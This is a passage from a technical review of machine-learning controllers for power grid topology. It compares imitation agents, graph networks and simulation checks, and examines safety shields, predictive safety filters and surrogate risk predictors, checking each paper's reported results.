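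Verify's extra 10.8 milliseconds is roughly the time one power flow takes with Grid2Op's default solver. This suggests that the means cover only the steps at which the agents were active, because the many quiet steps would otherwise have reduced the difference. If a full search takes a hybrid as long as it takes the expert, the means also imply that Verify+Greedy ran a full search at about 3% of these decisions and Verify+N-1 at about 2%. Their slowest decisions would still take roughly 0.7 and 4.7 seconds, respectively.

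The N-1 expert was designed for an intact grid, so both it and the Verify+N-1 hybrid switched to the greedy search while a line was out. Under unplanned outages, the N-1 expert still outperformed the greedy expert by more than ten percentage points. This advantage therefore comes from the other 16 hours of the day, when the N-1 expert prepares the grid for the possible loss of a line.

### Why the students beat their teachers

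Under unplanned outages, Verify+N-1 completed more days than the N-1 expert, and even the Naive agent did better than the greedy expert. The second result is easy to explain, because the network learned from both experts and could apply some of the N-1 expert's caution where the greedy expert has none. That does not explain how Verify+N-1, a hybrid, could beat the N-1 expert.

De Jong and colleagues think the network's bias against rare actions helps. An expert chooses a common action in many different states, which suggests that the resulting layout works under many conditions. A rare action may be best for only one pattern of demand. Suppose a common action would bring the worst loading down to 0.91 and a rare one to 0.90. The greedy expert would choose the rare action. The network would tend to choose the common one, which may work better an hour later, when demand has shifted.

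A year later, *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) added a second possible reason: the training data left out the days on which an expert failed, so the network never learned from the decisions that led to those failures.

Neither explanation has been tested directly. One test would be to restrict the greedy expert to its own most frequent actions and see whether it completes more days. The AlphaZero-based agent from the 2022 competition provides some indirect support, since simulating only the 25 actions its policy ranked highest kept the grid running longer than simulating all 2,000.

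A more recent example uses no simulation at inference time. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a decision tree with 100 leaves to imitate a reinforcement learning policy on a 14-bus grid. The tree completed 59 of 100 three-week episodes, and its teacher completed 37. The teacher had used 149 different actions in critical states, whereas the tree mostly chose between two. The tree may have done better because common actions are more robust. A simpler possible explanation is that the teacher was only partly trained and picked its actions with some randomness, while the tree always picks the same action in the same state. In one episode the tree also briefly pushed a line's loading above 1.2. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend action filters and contingency checks before any real use.

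### Does speed matter when a step lasts five minutes?

Computing time hardly matters for live operation on this grid, since even the N-1 expert's 4.7 seconds is under 2% of a five-minute step. An operator who chose the Naive agent to save those seconds would lose about six more days in every hundred under unplanned outages and gain nothing useful. The better argument for the hybrids is that they kept the grid running more often.

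Speed did matter for the research. The N-1 expert took 4.7 seconds per action, so its 51,716 actions represent about 68 hours of computing, while the network could produce as many in half a minute. The N-1 expert was too slow to generate training data with unplanned outages, and the greedy expert performed too poorly during them, so the network never trained on a day when a line failed partway through.

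The speed gap between the agents also depends on the solver. With lightsim2grid, a complete Grid2Op step on a 14-bus grid takes about 0.35 milliseconds. The greedy search took about as long as 63 single checks, so at that speed it would take about 22 milliseconds, and replacing it with a network would save very little time.

Testing every action is much harder on real grids. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) uses planning data from two European operators. The first operator's grid model has 168,596 possible substation reconfigurations and 752 outage cases, so testing each reconfiguration against each outage takes about 127 million power flows. The simulator lightsim2grid needs roughly 1 millisecond per power flow on a grid of 1,354 nodes. At that speed, a single processor core would take 37 hours. There are more than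 10^19 combinations of three reconfigurations and two line disconnections, which is too many to test.

Simulation has also become faster, though with some loss of accuracy. On a production grid, the linear solver in *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* computed 48 million power flows per second with one graphics processor and 371 million with eight. Westerbeck and colleagues used this solver in a search program to evaluate 768,064 combinations, each with all the outages, on the first operator's grid in three minutes. At that rate, testing each reconfiguration on its own would take about 40 seconds.

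But the linear results can differ from the full calculation by up to 10%. On the second operator's grid, only 16.9% of the search's candidates passed the full check. About a quarter failed because the linear calculation had predicted an improvement but the full one showed none, or even a deterioration. For many others, the full calculation did not converge, possibly because the voltage would have collapsed. To save time, the program first tests each candidate against the 20 outages that looked worst in the linear results and runs the complete set only if the candidate passes.

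This was day-ahead planning, where the time limit comes from the working day. Operators in Germany spend about 45 minutes looking for topology actions by hand, and those in Belgium try to finish within 30. Since operators also need time to review any proposals, Westerbeck and colleagues aimed for a total of 15 minutes, seven of which were spent loading and preparing the grid data. The full check was the main bottleneck in the search. A learned policy could reduce that bottleneck if it proposed candidates that passed the check more often, but their program does not use one.

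The results on their first grid also show a weakness of checks like Verify's. No single reconfiguration or disconnection helped, but some combinations cut the total overload across the outage cases from 1,269 to 160 megawatts. A check that tests one action at a time would have rejected every step of those solutions.

Two of the three researchers who developed the imitation agents work at TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. TenneT already has a tool, GridOptions, that uses fast power flow calculations to suggest topology actions. According to de Jong and colleagues, it covers only eight substations and is too slow for anything but day-ahead use. Its developers propose using machine learning to speed it up.

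### Ranking actions and simulating down the list

The network in the 2024 study learned only which action the expert chose. If the best action gave a loading of 0.85 and another gave 0.86, the training data treated the second as simply wrong, although either would have solved the problem. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, kept the information about the other actions. Their greedy expert had to simulate every action anyway, so they turned all of its results into soft labels, which are weights that add up to 1:

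$$\Psi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\left(1 - \rho^{\max}(s,a)\right)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\left(1 - \rho^{\max}(s,a')\right)/\tau\right)}$$

Here ρ^max(s, a) is the highest line loading that the simulator predicts for action a in state s. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best action. With their value of 0.01, each percentage point of extra loading divides an action's weight by about 2.7. For three actions, the labels would be:

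| Action | Simulated loading | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.86 | 0 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.95 | 0 | 0.00003 |

Hassouna and colleagues used the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition with a list of 2,030 actions. Their policy is a graph neural network, which treats each load, generator, storage unit and line end as a node and passes information along the connections between them. The network outputs a score for every action.

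When a line goes above 0.9, the agent sorts the actions by score and simulates them in order. It stops at the first one that brings every line below 0.9 and carries it out. If the ranking is good, this takes one or two simulations. If no action succeeds, the agent simulates all 2,030 and then does nothing.

That last rule looks like a mistake. If a line's loading is 1.20, the agent might find an action that lowers it to 0.95, reject it for missing the target, and leave the line overloaded. It could remember the best action found so far without running any extra simulations. Searches that find no action meeting the target are also the slowest. Hassouna and colleagues did not report decision times, but 2,030 simulations would take about 21 seconds with Grid2Op's default solver or just under one second with lightsim2grid.

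A second version of the agent simulates only the ten highest-ranked actions, each with and without the loss of a line, and takes the one with the lowest worst-case loading. If every one of them would leave an overload after some outage, it takes the action with the lowest loading on the grid as it stands. They tested both versions on 52 simulated weeks with 20 random seeds, using a scale on which doing nothing scores 0 and completing every week scores at least 80:

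| Agent | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy expert | 37.91 | 3.89 |
| Plain network, hard labels | 37.54 | 3.87 |
| Graph network, hard labels | 38.28 | 3.58 |
| Plain network, soft labels | 40.73 | 4.16 |
| Graph network, soft labels | 43.84 | 3.60 |
| Graph network, soft labels, N-1 check | 44.43 | 3.27 |

The two hard-label agents also simulated before acting, but they only matched their teacher. So on this grid, the improvement came from better training, and adding a simulation check to an imitation policy was not enough to beat the expert. Hassouna and colleagues give a reason similar to the 2024 study's. A network trained on soft labels can learn which actions are good enough in many states, and it ranks those actions highly even where another is slightly better.

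The headline 17% improvement on the greedy expert comes from the version with the N-1 check, but the improvement is already about 16% without it. The extra 0.59 points could easily be chance with 20 seeds, and the median score fell slightly with the check. N-1 checks made a large difference to the experts on the 14-bus grid, but the soft-label policy may already favour robust layouts, which would leave the check less to correct.

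A fault in how agents sent their actions to Grid2Op mattered more than the N-1 check. When a line was out of service, many stored actions still assigned it to a busbar, so Grid2Op rejected them as invalid. This could disable every action at the substations on both ends of the line, just when the agent needed them. Removing the missing line from the actions raised the score of an older reinforcement learning agent from 37.13 to 39.40.

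### Grids that differ from the training data

Lines go out of service for maintenance and construction, so a policy will often have to control a grid with a different layout from the ones it trained on. In their 2025 study, de Jong and colleagues tested networks trained with the original six outages on grids with either of two other lines missing. The plain network's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 34.7%.

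A plain network has separate weights for every input position. If a line was always in service during training, the network cannot learn what its absence means. A graph network applies the same weights to every line, and a missing line only removes a connection. It should therefore handle changes to the grid better, and it did, although the usual way of representing the grid as a graph has a flaw.

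The usual graph connects two objects in a substation only if they are on the same busbar, so no information passes directly between objects on different busbars, even though the policy has to decide whether to move an object from one to the other. De Jong and colleagues added a second type of connection between objects on different busbars of the same substation. The network with these connections scored 78.5% on familiar grids and 65.1% on the changed ones, against 73.0% and 61.1% for the network using the usual graph. A network trained on the changed grids reached 80.7%.

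They then let an opponent disconnect the two unfamiliar lines during the day and measured the share of days completed:

| Agent | Plain network | Usual graph network | Improved graph network | Improved graph network, trained on these outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 83.7% | 86.1% | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| Verify | 87.9% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| Verify+Greedy | 93.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 97.8% |
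| Verify+N-1 | 94.5% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 98.5% |

The plain and improved networks differed by 30 percentage points in accuracy but by only about four in days completed. Several actions often work equally well, and many of the errors fall on the same few difficult days. Simulation reduced the difference in days completed to less than one point for Verify+N-1. The last column remained about three points ahead of the improved network even with a full search, so simulation made up for a weaker type of network much better than for missing training data.

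The improved network takes 3.84 milliseconds per decision, 3.3 more than the plain one. Under these unfamiliar outages, switching to it gained the Naive agent about as many days as adding a simulation check to the plain network, which took 10.8 milliseconds. With a faster solver, the check would be the faster option. The two can also be combined, and the improved network with a check completed 91.5% of days.

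Losing one line from a 14-bus grid is a small change. On the day of the Czech blackout in 2025, 13 lines were out of service before the first fault, and the dispatchers had rearranged a substation that morning. A policy for such a grid would need training on many combinations of outages, and the expert that supplies the examples would have to run more simulations for each one.

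## A simulation check that can veto the policy

A shield tests a policy's proposed action and replaces it if the test fails. The Verify agent of de Jong and colleagues has a simple one. Malik (2026) uses a similar shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, but makes the much stronger claim that safety becomes a "runtime invariant", meaning that it holds at every step however good or bad the policy is. The paper's own results contradict this. A shield that looks only one step ahead can approve an action that leaves the controller with no safe action afterwards.

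### The shield and the four agents

At each step of a Grid2Op run, the policy proposes an action ã and the shield simulates it one step ahead. It accepts the action if

$$\max_{\ell}\; \rho_\ell\big(f(s,\tilde a)\big) \le \rho_{\max}$$

where f(s, ã) is the predicted state and ρ_max is typically 1.0. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest safe action,

$$a = \arg\min_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert a' - \tilde a \rVert_0$$

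Here A_safe(s) is the set of actions that pass the same test, and the double bars denote the number of control changes by which two actions differ. In practice, the shield searches only a short prepared list of actions that tend to relieve overloads.

Malik compares four agents:

- The flat agent is a single policy that outputs grid actions directly, without a shield.
- The shield-only agent puts the shield behind a simple policy.
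- The hierarchy-only agent has a high-level policy that proposes topology goals, without a shield.
- The full system combines the high-level policy with the shield.

The paper describes several details in two different ways:

| Detail | One description | Another description |
|---|---|---|
| Loading limit in the test | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Replacement for a rejected action | Nearest safe action | Do nothing |
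| How far the shield looks ahead | One step | "A short horizon" |
| Available actions | Switching lines off and on, redispatch, reconfiguration | Doing nothing or disconnecting one line |
| Policy of the shield-only agent | Random or rule-based | The trained flat policy |
| Size of the larger grid | 59 lines | 118 buses |

According to *Available environments* in Grid2Op's documentation, the larger grid is the same one used in the robustness track of the 2020 competition. It is part of a 118-bus grid and has 36 substations, 59 lines, 22 generators and 37 loads. The word "large" in its name refers to the amount of data, about 250 years' worth.

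If the only actions are doing nothing and disconnecting one line, the two replacement rules lead to the same action whenever doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing differs from the proposed disconnection by one change, while any other disconnection differs by two, so doing nothing is the nearest safe action. If doing nothing would leave a line over its limit, a search might still find a disconnection that helps, whereas the fixed fallback leaves the overload in place.

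It is also unclear what the hierarchy consists of. In the appendix, the lower of its two layers is the shield, so removing the shield would leave a single policy, much like the flat agent. The published text also contains an instruction to replace two figures with images from a draft, which is a reason to treat its numbers with some caution.

### What the agents achieved

Every run stops after 200 steps, or 16 hours and 40 minutes of grid time. Peak loading is the highest line loading in each episode, averaged over the episodes.

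| Test | Episodes | Agent | Mean steps | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, normal | 30 | Flat | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| | | Flat with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| | | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | – |
| 14 substations, line outage | 20 | Flat | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | | Flat with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | | Full system | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
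| | | Full system, stricter filter | 200.0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Unnamed new grid | 20 | Full system | 190.2 | 0.84 | 0.1 |
| 36 substations | 5 (the paper's default) | Flat | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | | Shield-only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | | Hierarchy-only | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | | Full system | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

A separate table for the full system on the 36-substation grid lists 10.0 vetoes per episode instead of 12.4. Mean rewards in the normal test followed the same order as survival, at 2,412 with the shield, 1,820 for the flat policy and 611 for random actions. The full system's rewards were 3,167 on the unnamed grid and 10,619 on the 36-substation grid, but rewards on different grids are not comparable.

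In normal operation, the shield recovered almost two thirds of the steps that the flat policy lost. But Malik gives no standard deviations, and four early failures could explain the gap of 23 steps per episode, which is about 700 steps over 30 episodes. The benefit is much clearer after a line outage, where the shield tripled the flat policy's survival.

The full system survived all 20 outage episodes with only five vetoes from the shield, so most of the improvement over the shielded flat policy probably came from better proposals. The outage results do not include a run of the high-level policy without the shield, which would have tested this.

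We can learn little about the shield from the 36-substation grid, because all four agents lasted the full 200 steps. The flat policy's peak loading was practically the same as the full system's. The grid may not have needed much control over so few steps, since agents in the 2020 competition had to survive 2,016 steps on it and there is no result for an agent that does nothing.

Malik trained the policies on the 14-substation grid and used them on the larger one without retraining. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and the paper does not explain how one trained on 20 lines could control 59.

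### Is safety independent of the policy?

Even with the shield, safety depends on the policy. Random actions with the shield lasted 102 steps on average, while the learned policy lasted 188 with the shield and 164 without it. The 62-step gap between random actions with the shield and the learned policy without it is too large to be explained by a few unlucky episodes.

The outage test contradicts the claim more directly. The shielded flat policy reached an average peak loading of 1.14, although the shield is supposed to keep every line at or below 1.0. Some of this overload probably comes from the outage itself, which the one-step simulation does not predict.

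Unlike the Verify agent's rule, the acceptance rule rejects an action that would lower a line's loading from 1.20 to 1.05. If the shield falls back on doing nothing, the line stays at 1.20.

Random actions can also ruin a grid without any sudden fault. If the agents could disconnect lines but not reconnect them, as the appendix suggests, each disconnection might pass the check but leave the grid with slightly less capacity. When demand rose, no safe action would remain. This would explain why so many of the random agent's runs ended early even though their peak loading averaged only 0.96.

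### An action that is safe now and fatal later

A one-step check can approve an action that leaves no safe action later. For example, a town gets its power over a single line with a limit of 100 MW. Demand is 105 MW now, will be 107 MW at the next step, and will then stay at 95 MW. The town's battery holds enough energy to supply 15 MW for one step, and the controller can divide this energy between steps.

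| | Action a: discharge 10 MW | Action b: discharge 7 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Loading now | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Battery power left for the next step | 5 MW | 8 MW |
| Lowest possible loading at the next step | 1.02 | 0.99 |

Both actions pass the one-step check, and a greedy expert would prefer action a. After action a, no action at the next step can keep the line within its limit, however many candidates the controller simulates. Grid2Op's cooldown periods can cause the same problem for topology actions, since an action that helps slightly now may block the one the agent will need in ten minutes.

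Simulating two steps would expose this dead end, but another could lie at the third step or the tenth. To avoid dead ends altogether, a controller needs recursive feasibility. This means that if it has an acceptable action now and follows its own rules, it will also have an acceptable action at the next step. If F is the set of states in which at least one action passes the check, then

$$x_k \in F \;\Rightarrow\; x_{k+1} \in F$$

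The same argument applies at step k + 1, so the controller never runs out of acceptable actions. A one-step limit on line loading does not guarantee this. In the example, the grid is in F before action a and outside it afterwards.

A one-step test can be enough if it tests the right quantity. Let h be the battery power left minus the 7 MW that the next step will require. After action a, h is 5 − 7 = −2, and after action b it is 8 − 7 = 1. Requiring h to be at least zero would rule out action a immediately. A function of this type is a control barrier function, and Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the general condition:

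$$h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x_k)\big)$$

The function α increases from zero and never exceeds its argument, so h can fall towards zero but cannot become negative. The hard part is finding a valid h for a complicated nonlinear system. Malik labels some of the shielded agents "CBF", for control barrier function, but the obvious candidate for h, the margin between the highest loading and 1.0, is not valid, because it is still +0.05 after action a, when an overload is already unavoidable.

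### Accepting an action only if there is a way back

Two related designs avoid the need to find a barrier function by simulating a route back to safety. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced the predictive safety filter for nonlinear systems. At each step, it looks for a sequence of N actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal and ends in a known safe set S:

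$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i \in X,\;\; u_i \in U,\;\; x_N \in S$$

X and U are the sets of allowed states and actions, and x_0 is the current state. S is a set of states in which a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter executes only the first action, u_0, and plans again at the next step. If the policy's proposed action can be the first action of a plan that meets these constraints, the filter leaves it unchanged.

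In the battery example, S is the condition after the peak, when the line can carry the town's demand without the battery. The battery must supply at least 5 MW now and 7 MW at the next step, and it has 15 MW in total, so the first discharge has to be between 5 and 8 MW. If the policy proposes 10 MW, the filter reduces it to 8 MW. The loading is then 0.97 now and exactly 1.00 at the next step.

If the filter can't find a new plan of full length, it can still use the old one, because the N − 1 actions left after the first still lead to S. The filter can follow them, or a better plan of the same length, until it finds a full plan again or reaches S, so it has a safe action at every step.

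Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that a policy had to swing upright without passing the vertical by more than 5 degrees. The safe set contained the states in which the pendulum hung nearly still, and the filter planned 20 steps ahead. The policy broke the limit without the filter. With it, the policy learned the task in eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, and never broke the limit.

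Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, replaced the search for a plan with a fixed backup policy, such as braking to a stop. The shield works as follows:

1. It simulates the learned policy's action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the backup policy reaches the safe set without breaking a limit on the way, the controller carries out the learned policy's action.
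4. Otherwise, the controller carries out the backup policy's action.

A state is recoverable if the backup policy succeeds from it. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield accepts the learned action, the next state is recoverable too, because that is what the shield tested. If it rejects the action, the backup policy takes one step along a route that leads to the safe set, so the next state is also recoverable. By induction, the system stays safe for as long as it runs.

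This proof assumes nothing about the learned policy, so even random actions would be safe behind this shield, though they would achieve little. The independence Malik claims is therefore possible, but the shield has to check both the next state and whether there is a way back from it.

In the battery example, the backup policy could discharge just enough to hold the line at 100 MW. If the learned policy proposes 10 MW, the simulation shows that the backup would run short at the next step, so the shield discharges 5 MW instead. A proposal of 7 MW passes unchanged. The predictive filter would have reduced the 10 MW proposal only to 8 MW, because it can search for the closest safe action, while model predictive shielding can only accept the proposal or switch to the backup.

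Bastani tested the method on a cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within about 8.6 degrees of upright. Bastani trained the policy on 200-step runs. On 1,000-step runs, the policy was almost never in a safe state unless the shield was on, which kept it safe the whole time. On 200-step runs, the policy was completely safe even without the shield and travelled farther than with it, so the shield reduced performance without preventing any failures.

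### What the guarantees assume

Bastani's proof requires a known, deterministic model, accurate measurements and a starting point inside the safe set. The battery example makes similar assumptions. If demand at the next step were 109 MW instead of 107, the plan that began with 8 MW would leave the line at 102 MW.

The predictive filter can allow for such errors by planning with a margin. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that the model's error stays within a sufficiently small bound with a chosen probability, and that feedback can correct small deviations from the plan. They then tighten the limits on each successive step:

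$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

Here ρ describes how quickly feedback reduces a deviation, not line loading. With the paper's values of ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the limits are about 38% tighter by the end of the 20-step plan. A less accurate model needs more margin, so the filter rejects more safe actions. The guarantee also becomes probabilistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) makes a similar change to shielding, using a learned model with uncertainty estimates to certify that states are recoverable with high probability.

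An unexpected disturbance can still put the system in a state where no safe plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the original filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. This solution steers the system back to states where the normal filter works. Malik's shield would need something similar after an outage, when there may be no single action that brings every line below its limit. None of these methods detects a wrong model or falsified measurements by itself.

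### The cost in time and in caution

Model predictive shielding needs up to N + 1 simulated steps per decision. If it is about to miss a deadline, the shield can stop early and treat the state as unrecoverable. The controller then uses the backup action, which it showed to be safe at the previous step. A predictive filter has to solve an optimisation problem instead. Schoellig and colleagues note that this is a relatively simple quadratic problem if the system and its limits are linear, but a harder, nonconvex one if the system is nonlinear.

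Both designs can be too cautious. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compared model predictive shielding with a method called gatekeeper. The usual shield asks whether the backup would work if it took over after one step. gatekeeper tries many later switching times and accepts the learned or otherwise task-oriented policy if any of them works. The averages below come from five simulated trials per task:

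| Task | Method | Policy left in control | Reached the goal | Mean time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| | gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| | gatekeeper, in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 1.30 ms |
| Car on a highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
| | gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |
| | gatekeeper, in parallel | 100% | Yes | 2.97 ms |

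A fast obstacle as wide as the hallway kept coming past, and the robot could hide from it in a side pocket. The ordinary shield sent the robot back to the pocket each time, so the robot was safe but never reached the goal. gatekeeper let the robot leave once a later retreat was possible. Running the extra simulations in parallel removed nearly all the added time.

More detailed simulation takes much longer. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses a full physics model to check where a four-legged robot will put its feet. If the model predicts a collision, the filter simulates 512 footstep sequences in each of three rounds, with about 150 physics steps per sequence, or some 230,000 steps in all. Even on a graphics processor, it plans only three times a second, while the walking policy acts 50 times a second, so the filter runs alongside the policy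 instead of holding up each action. It penalises collisions but does not forbid them, and in simulation it reduced them substantially without eliminating them.

Some policies give several distinct options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Filtering each option separately multiplies the number of optimisation problems. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) combines the options into a single problem at each step, using plans one or two seconds long.

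Training can do some of the computation in advance. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning a backup policy on one graphics processor took about 14 minutes for a simple wheeled robot and 40 minutes for a quadrotor. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), training a planner for a drifting car took 19 hours 15 minutes with the filter and 16 hours 43 minutes without it. The trained planner, with its filter, took 72% less time per decision than one that optimised every move. The paper suggests dropping the filter after enough training if time is critical, but this would also remove the safety guarantee.

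### A way back for a power grid

These tests used robots, vehicles and pendulums, most of which have an obvious safe state, such as standing still. A grid has no such state, because demand keeps changing. The nearest equivalent might be a layout that meets the N-1 criterion throughout the forecast peak, with redispatch as the backup policy and disconnecting some customers as a last resort.

The computing time would be manageable. Grid2Op's environment for the 2023 competition provides forecasts 12 steps, or one hour, ahead. Simulating the policy's action and then 11 steps of a fixed backup policy takes 12 power flows, or 0.12 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. To allow for a line outage immediately after the action, the controller could repeat the simulation for each of 20 outages, for a total of about 2.5 seconds. Timings from Hunkemöller and colleagues imply that covering all single outages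 on their 2,869-bus grid would take about six seconds on 80 processor cores.

Finding one backup policy that works after every listed outage would be harder. If the policy failed for even one outage, the shield would reject the proposed action, although a different remedy might have worked. The controller could try several backup policies and accept the action if, for each outage, at least one of them worked, but this would take more simulation.

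## Replacing most simulator calls with a learned risk predictor

Simulating one action with every listed outage can take seconds on a large grid, and comparing thousands of actions takes far more computing. A surrogate, a trained model that predicts the simulator's output, can reduce that computing. Dogoulis and Cordy use one in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* to rank tens of thousands of topology actions without simulating them. Their agent comes close to an exhaustive search on two test grids but does much worse than a specialised agent on a third. They don't describe simulating the action it finally chooses, so an action chosen because of a wrong prediction would be applied to the grid unchecked.

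### From predicted loadings to an action

The agent does nothing while the highest line loading is below a threshold. Above it, the agent goes through four steps:

1. A graph neural network, trained on simulator results, predicts the highest line loading after each available action. This prediction is the action's risk.
2. The agent keeps the K actions with the lowest predicted risk. On the two larger grids, K is 512, out of 66,978 and 73,357 actions.
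3. It converts the risks of these candidates into probabilities, called a Gibbs prior.
4. It combines the prior with the scores of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and chooses an action.

For the third step, each action a with predicted loading ρ̂(a) gets a score, and the scores determine the prior:

$$\text{score}(a) = -\frac{\hat\rho(a)}{\tau}, \qquad p(a) = \frac{e^{\,\text{score}(a)}}{\sum_{a' \in A_K} e^{\,\text{score}(a')}}$$

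A_K is the set of K candidates. The name "Gibbs" comes from physics, where a Gibbs distribution gives lower-energy states higher probability. Hassouna and colleagues used the same formula, including the temperature τ, for their soft labels, but they took the loadings from the simulator.

The policy gives each action its own score z(a), based on what earned high rewards in training. The agent adds the two with a weight β and converts the totals into probabilities in the same way:

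$$\text{total}(a) = z(a) + \beta \cdot \text{score}(a)$$

Take three candidates, with τ = 0.05 and β = 1:

| Action | Predicted loading | Gibbs prior | Policy's score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.23 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| C | 1.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |

The prior ranks A above B, but the policy prefers B strongly enough to reverse the order. This can be sensible, because the risk covers only the state right after the action, and the policy may have learned that B works better over the following hours. With β above 1.25, A would rank above B.

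The prior discourages predicted overloads but does not forbid them. C would rank first despite its predicted loading of 1.10 if the policy scored it more than 3.6 points above A and scored B no higher than A. The second step also allows predicted overloads, since it keeps the 512 actions with the lowest risks even if all of those risks are above 1.0.

### Results on three grids

On a 14-bus grid, the surrogate-based agent matched a greedy expert, which Dogoulis and Cordy call the greedy oracle. Both survived all 2,017 steps (one week) of every test episode, with mean rewards of 127,822.5 for the agent and 127,822.8 for the oracle. The agent took 0.032 milliseconds per step and the oracle took 0.190. The plain policy, trained with a standard method, PPO, earned 106,856.

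A one-week test on this grid may be too easy to separate good agents. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, agents on a 14-bus grid had to last four weeks, or 8,064 steps. A tree search with up to 250 simulations per step survived 7,937 steps on average, while the best policy without such a search averaged 7,403.

The larger grids are harder:

| Grid | Agent | Mean reward | Mean steps survived | Mean time per step |
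|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 substations | Random | 1,138 | 42.6 | 0.005 ms |
| | Plain policy | 120,541 | 1,390.8 | 4.081 ms |
| | Greedy oracle | 158,549 | 1,866.8 | 184.199 ms |
| | Surrogate and policy | 149,963 | 1,774.2 | 0.924 ms |
| 118 substations | Random | 1,038 | 13.2 | 0.006 ms |
| | Plain policy | 23,831 | 113.4 | 18.477 ms |
| | LJN, topology actions only | 137,421 | 717.6 | 81.495 ms |
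| | Surrogate and policy | 84,644 | 435.4 | 32.405 ms |

On 36 substations, the agent earned 94.6% of the oracle's reward in about 1/200 of the time. The reward here mostly reflects how long each agent survived, since both earned about 85 points per step survived.

The 118-substation grid represents a possible French system around 2035, with much more wind and solar power, maintenance outages and an opponent that can disconnect up to three lines at once. The surrogate-based agent lasted almost four times as long as the plain policy. LJN, the 2023 competition agent from the French company La Javaness, lasted much longer still, even though it was restricted here to topology actions. Part of its lead may come from the action limits, since the environment allows actions at up to three substations and on three lines per step, whereas Dogoulis and Cordy limit their agent to one action at a time.

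The surrogate-based agent was 49 milliseconds faster per step than LJN, but it kept the grid running for about 23 fewer hours on average. An operator with five minutes per step would gladly accept the extra computing time to keep the grid running longer.

### How strong is the evidence?

Dogoulis and Cordy tested five episodes per grid and report no standard deviations. On the 36-substation grid, the plain policy's shortfall was 383 steps per episode, or 1,917 in total, and one very early blackout could account for all of it. The oracle's lead over the surrogate-based agent, 463 steps in total, could also come from a single episode.

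The reported episode lengths are also inconsistent. Dogoulis and Cordy give 864 steps, or three days, for both larger grids, but three of their agents survived well over 1,000 steps on average on the 36-substation grid. If episodes on the 118-substation grid did last 864 steps, the surrogate-based agent survived for 50% of the steps and LJN for 83%. If they lasted 2,017 steps, as on the smallest grid, the figures are 22% and 36%. The ranking is the same either way, but the lower figures would make both agents look far from usable.

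The reported decision times are averages over all steps, including those where the agent has nothing to decide, and no worst-case time is given. On the 14-bus grid, the plain policy took 0.009 milliseconds per step and random choice took 0.008, so the policy's network almost certainly did not run on most steps.

The oracle's figures give a rough estimate of how long a real decision takes. At 0.5 milliseconds per simulated action, testing all 66,978 actions takes about 33 seconds, so a mean of 184 milliseconds per step implies about one full search every 180 steps. If the surrogate-based agent acted equally often, each of its decisions took around 170 milliseconds, not 0.9. That is still about 200 times faster than the oracle and quick enough for any grid operator, but too slow for a system that must react within a few milliseconds.

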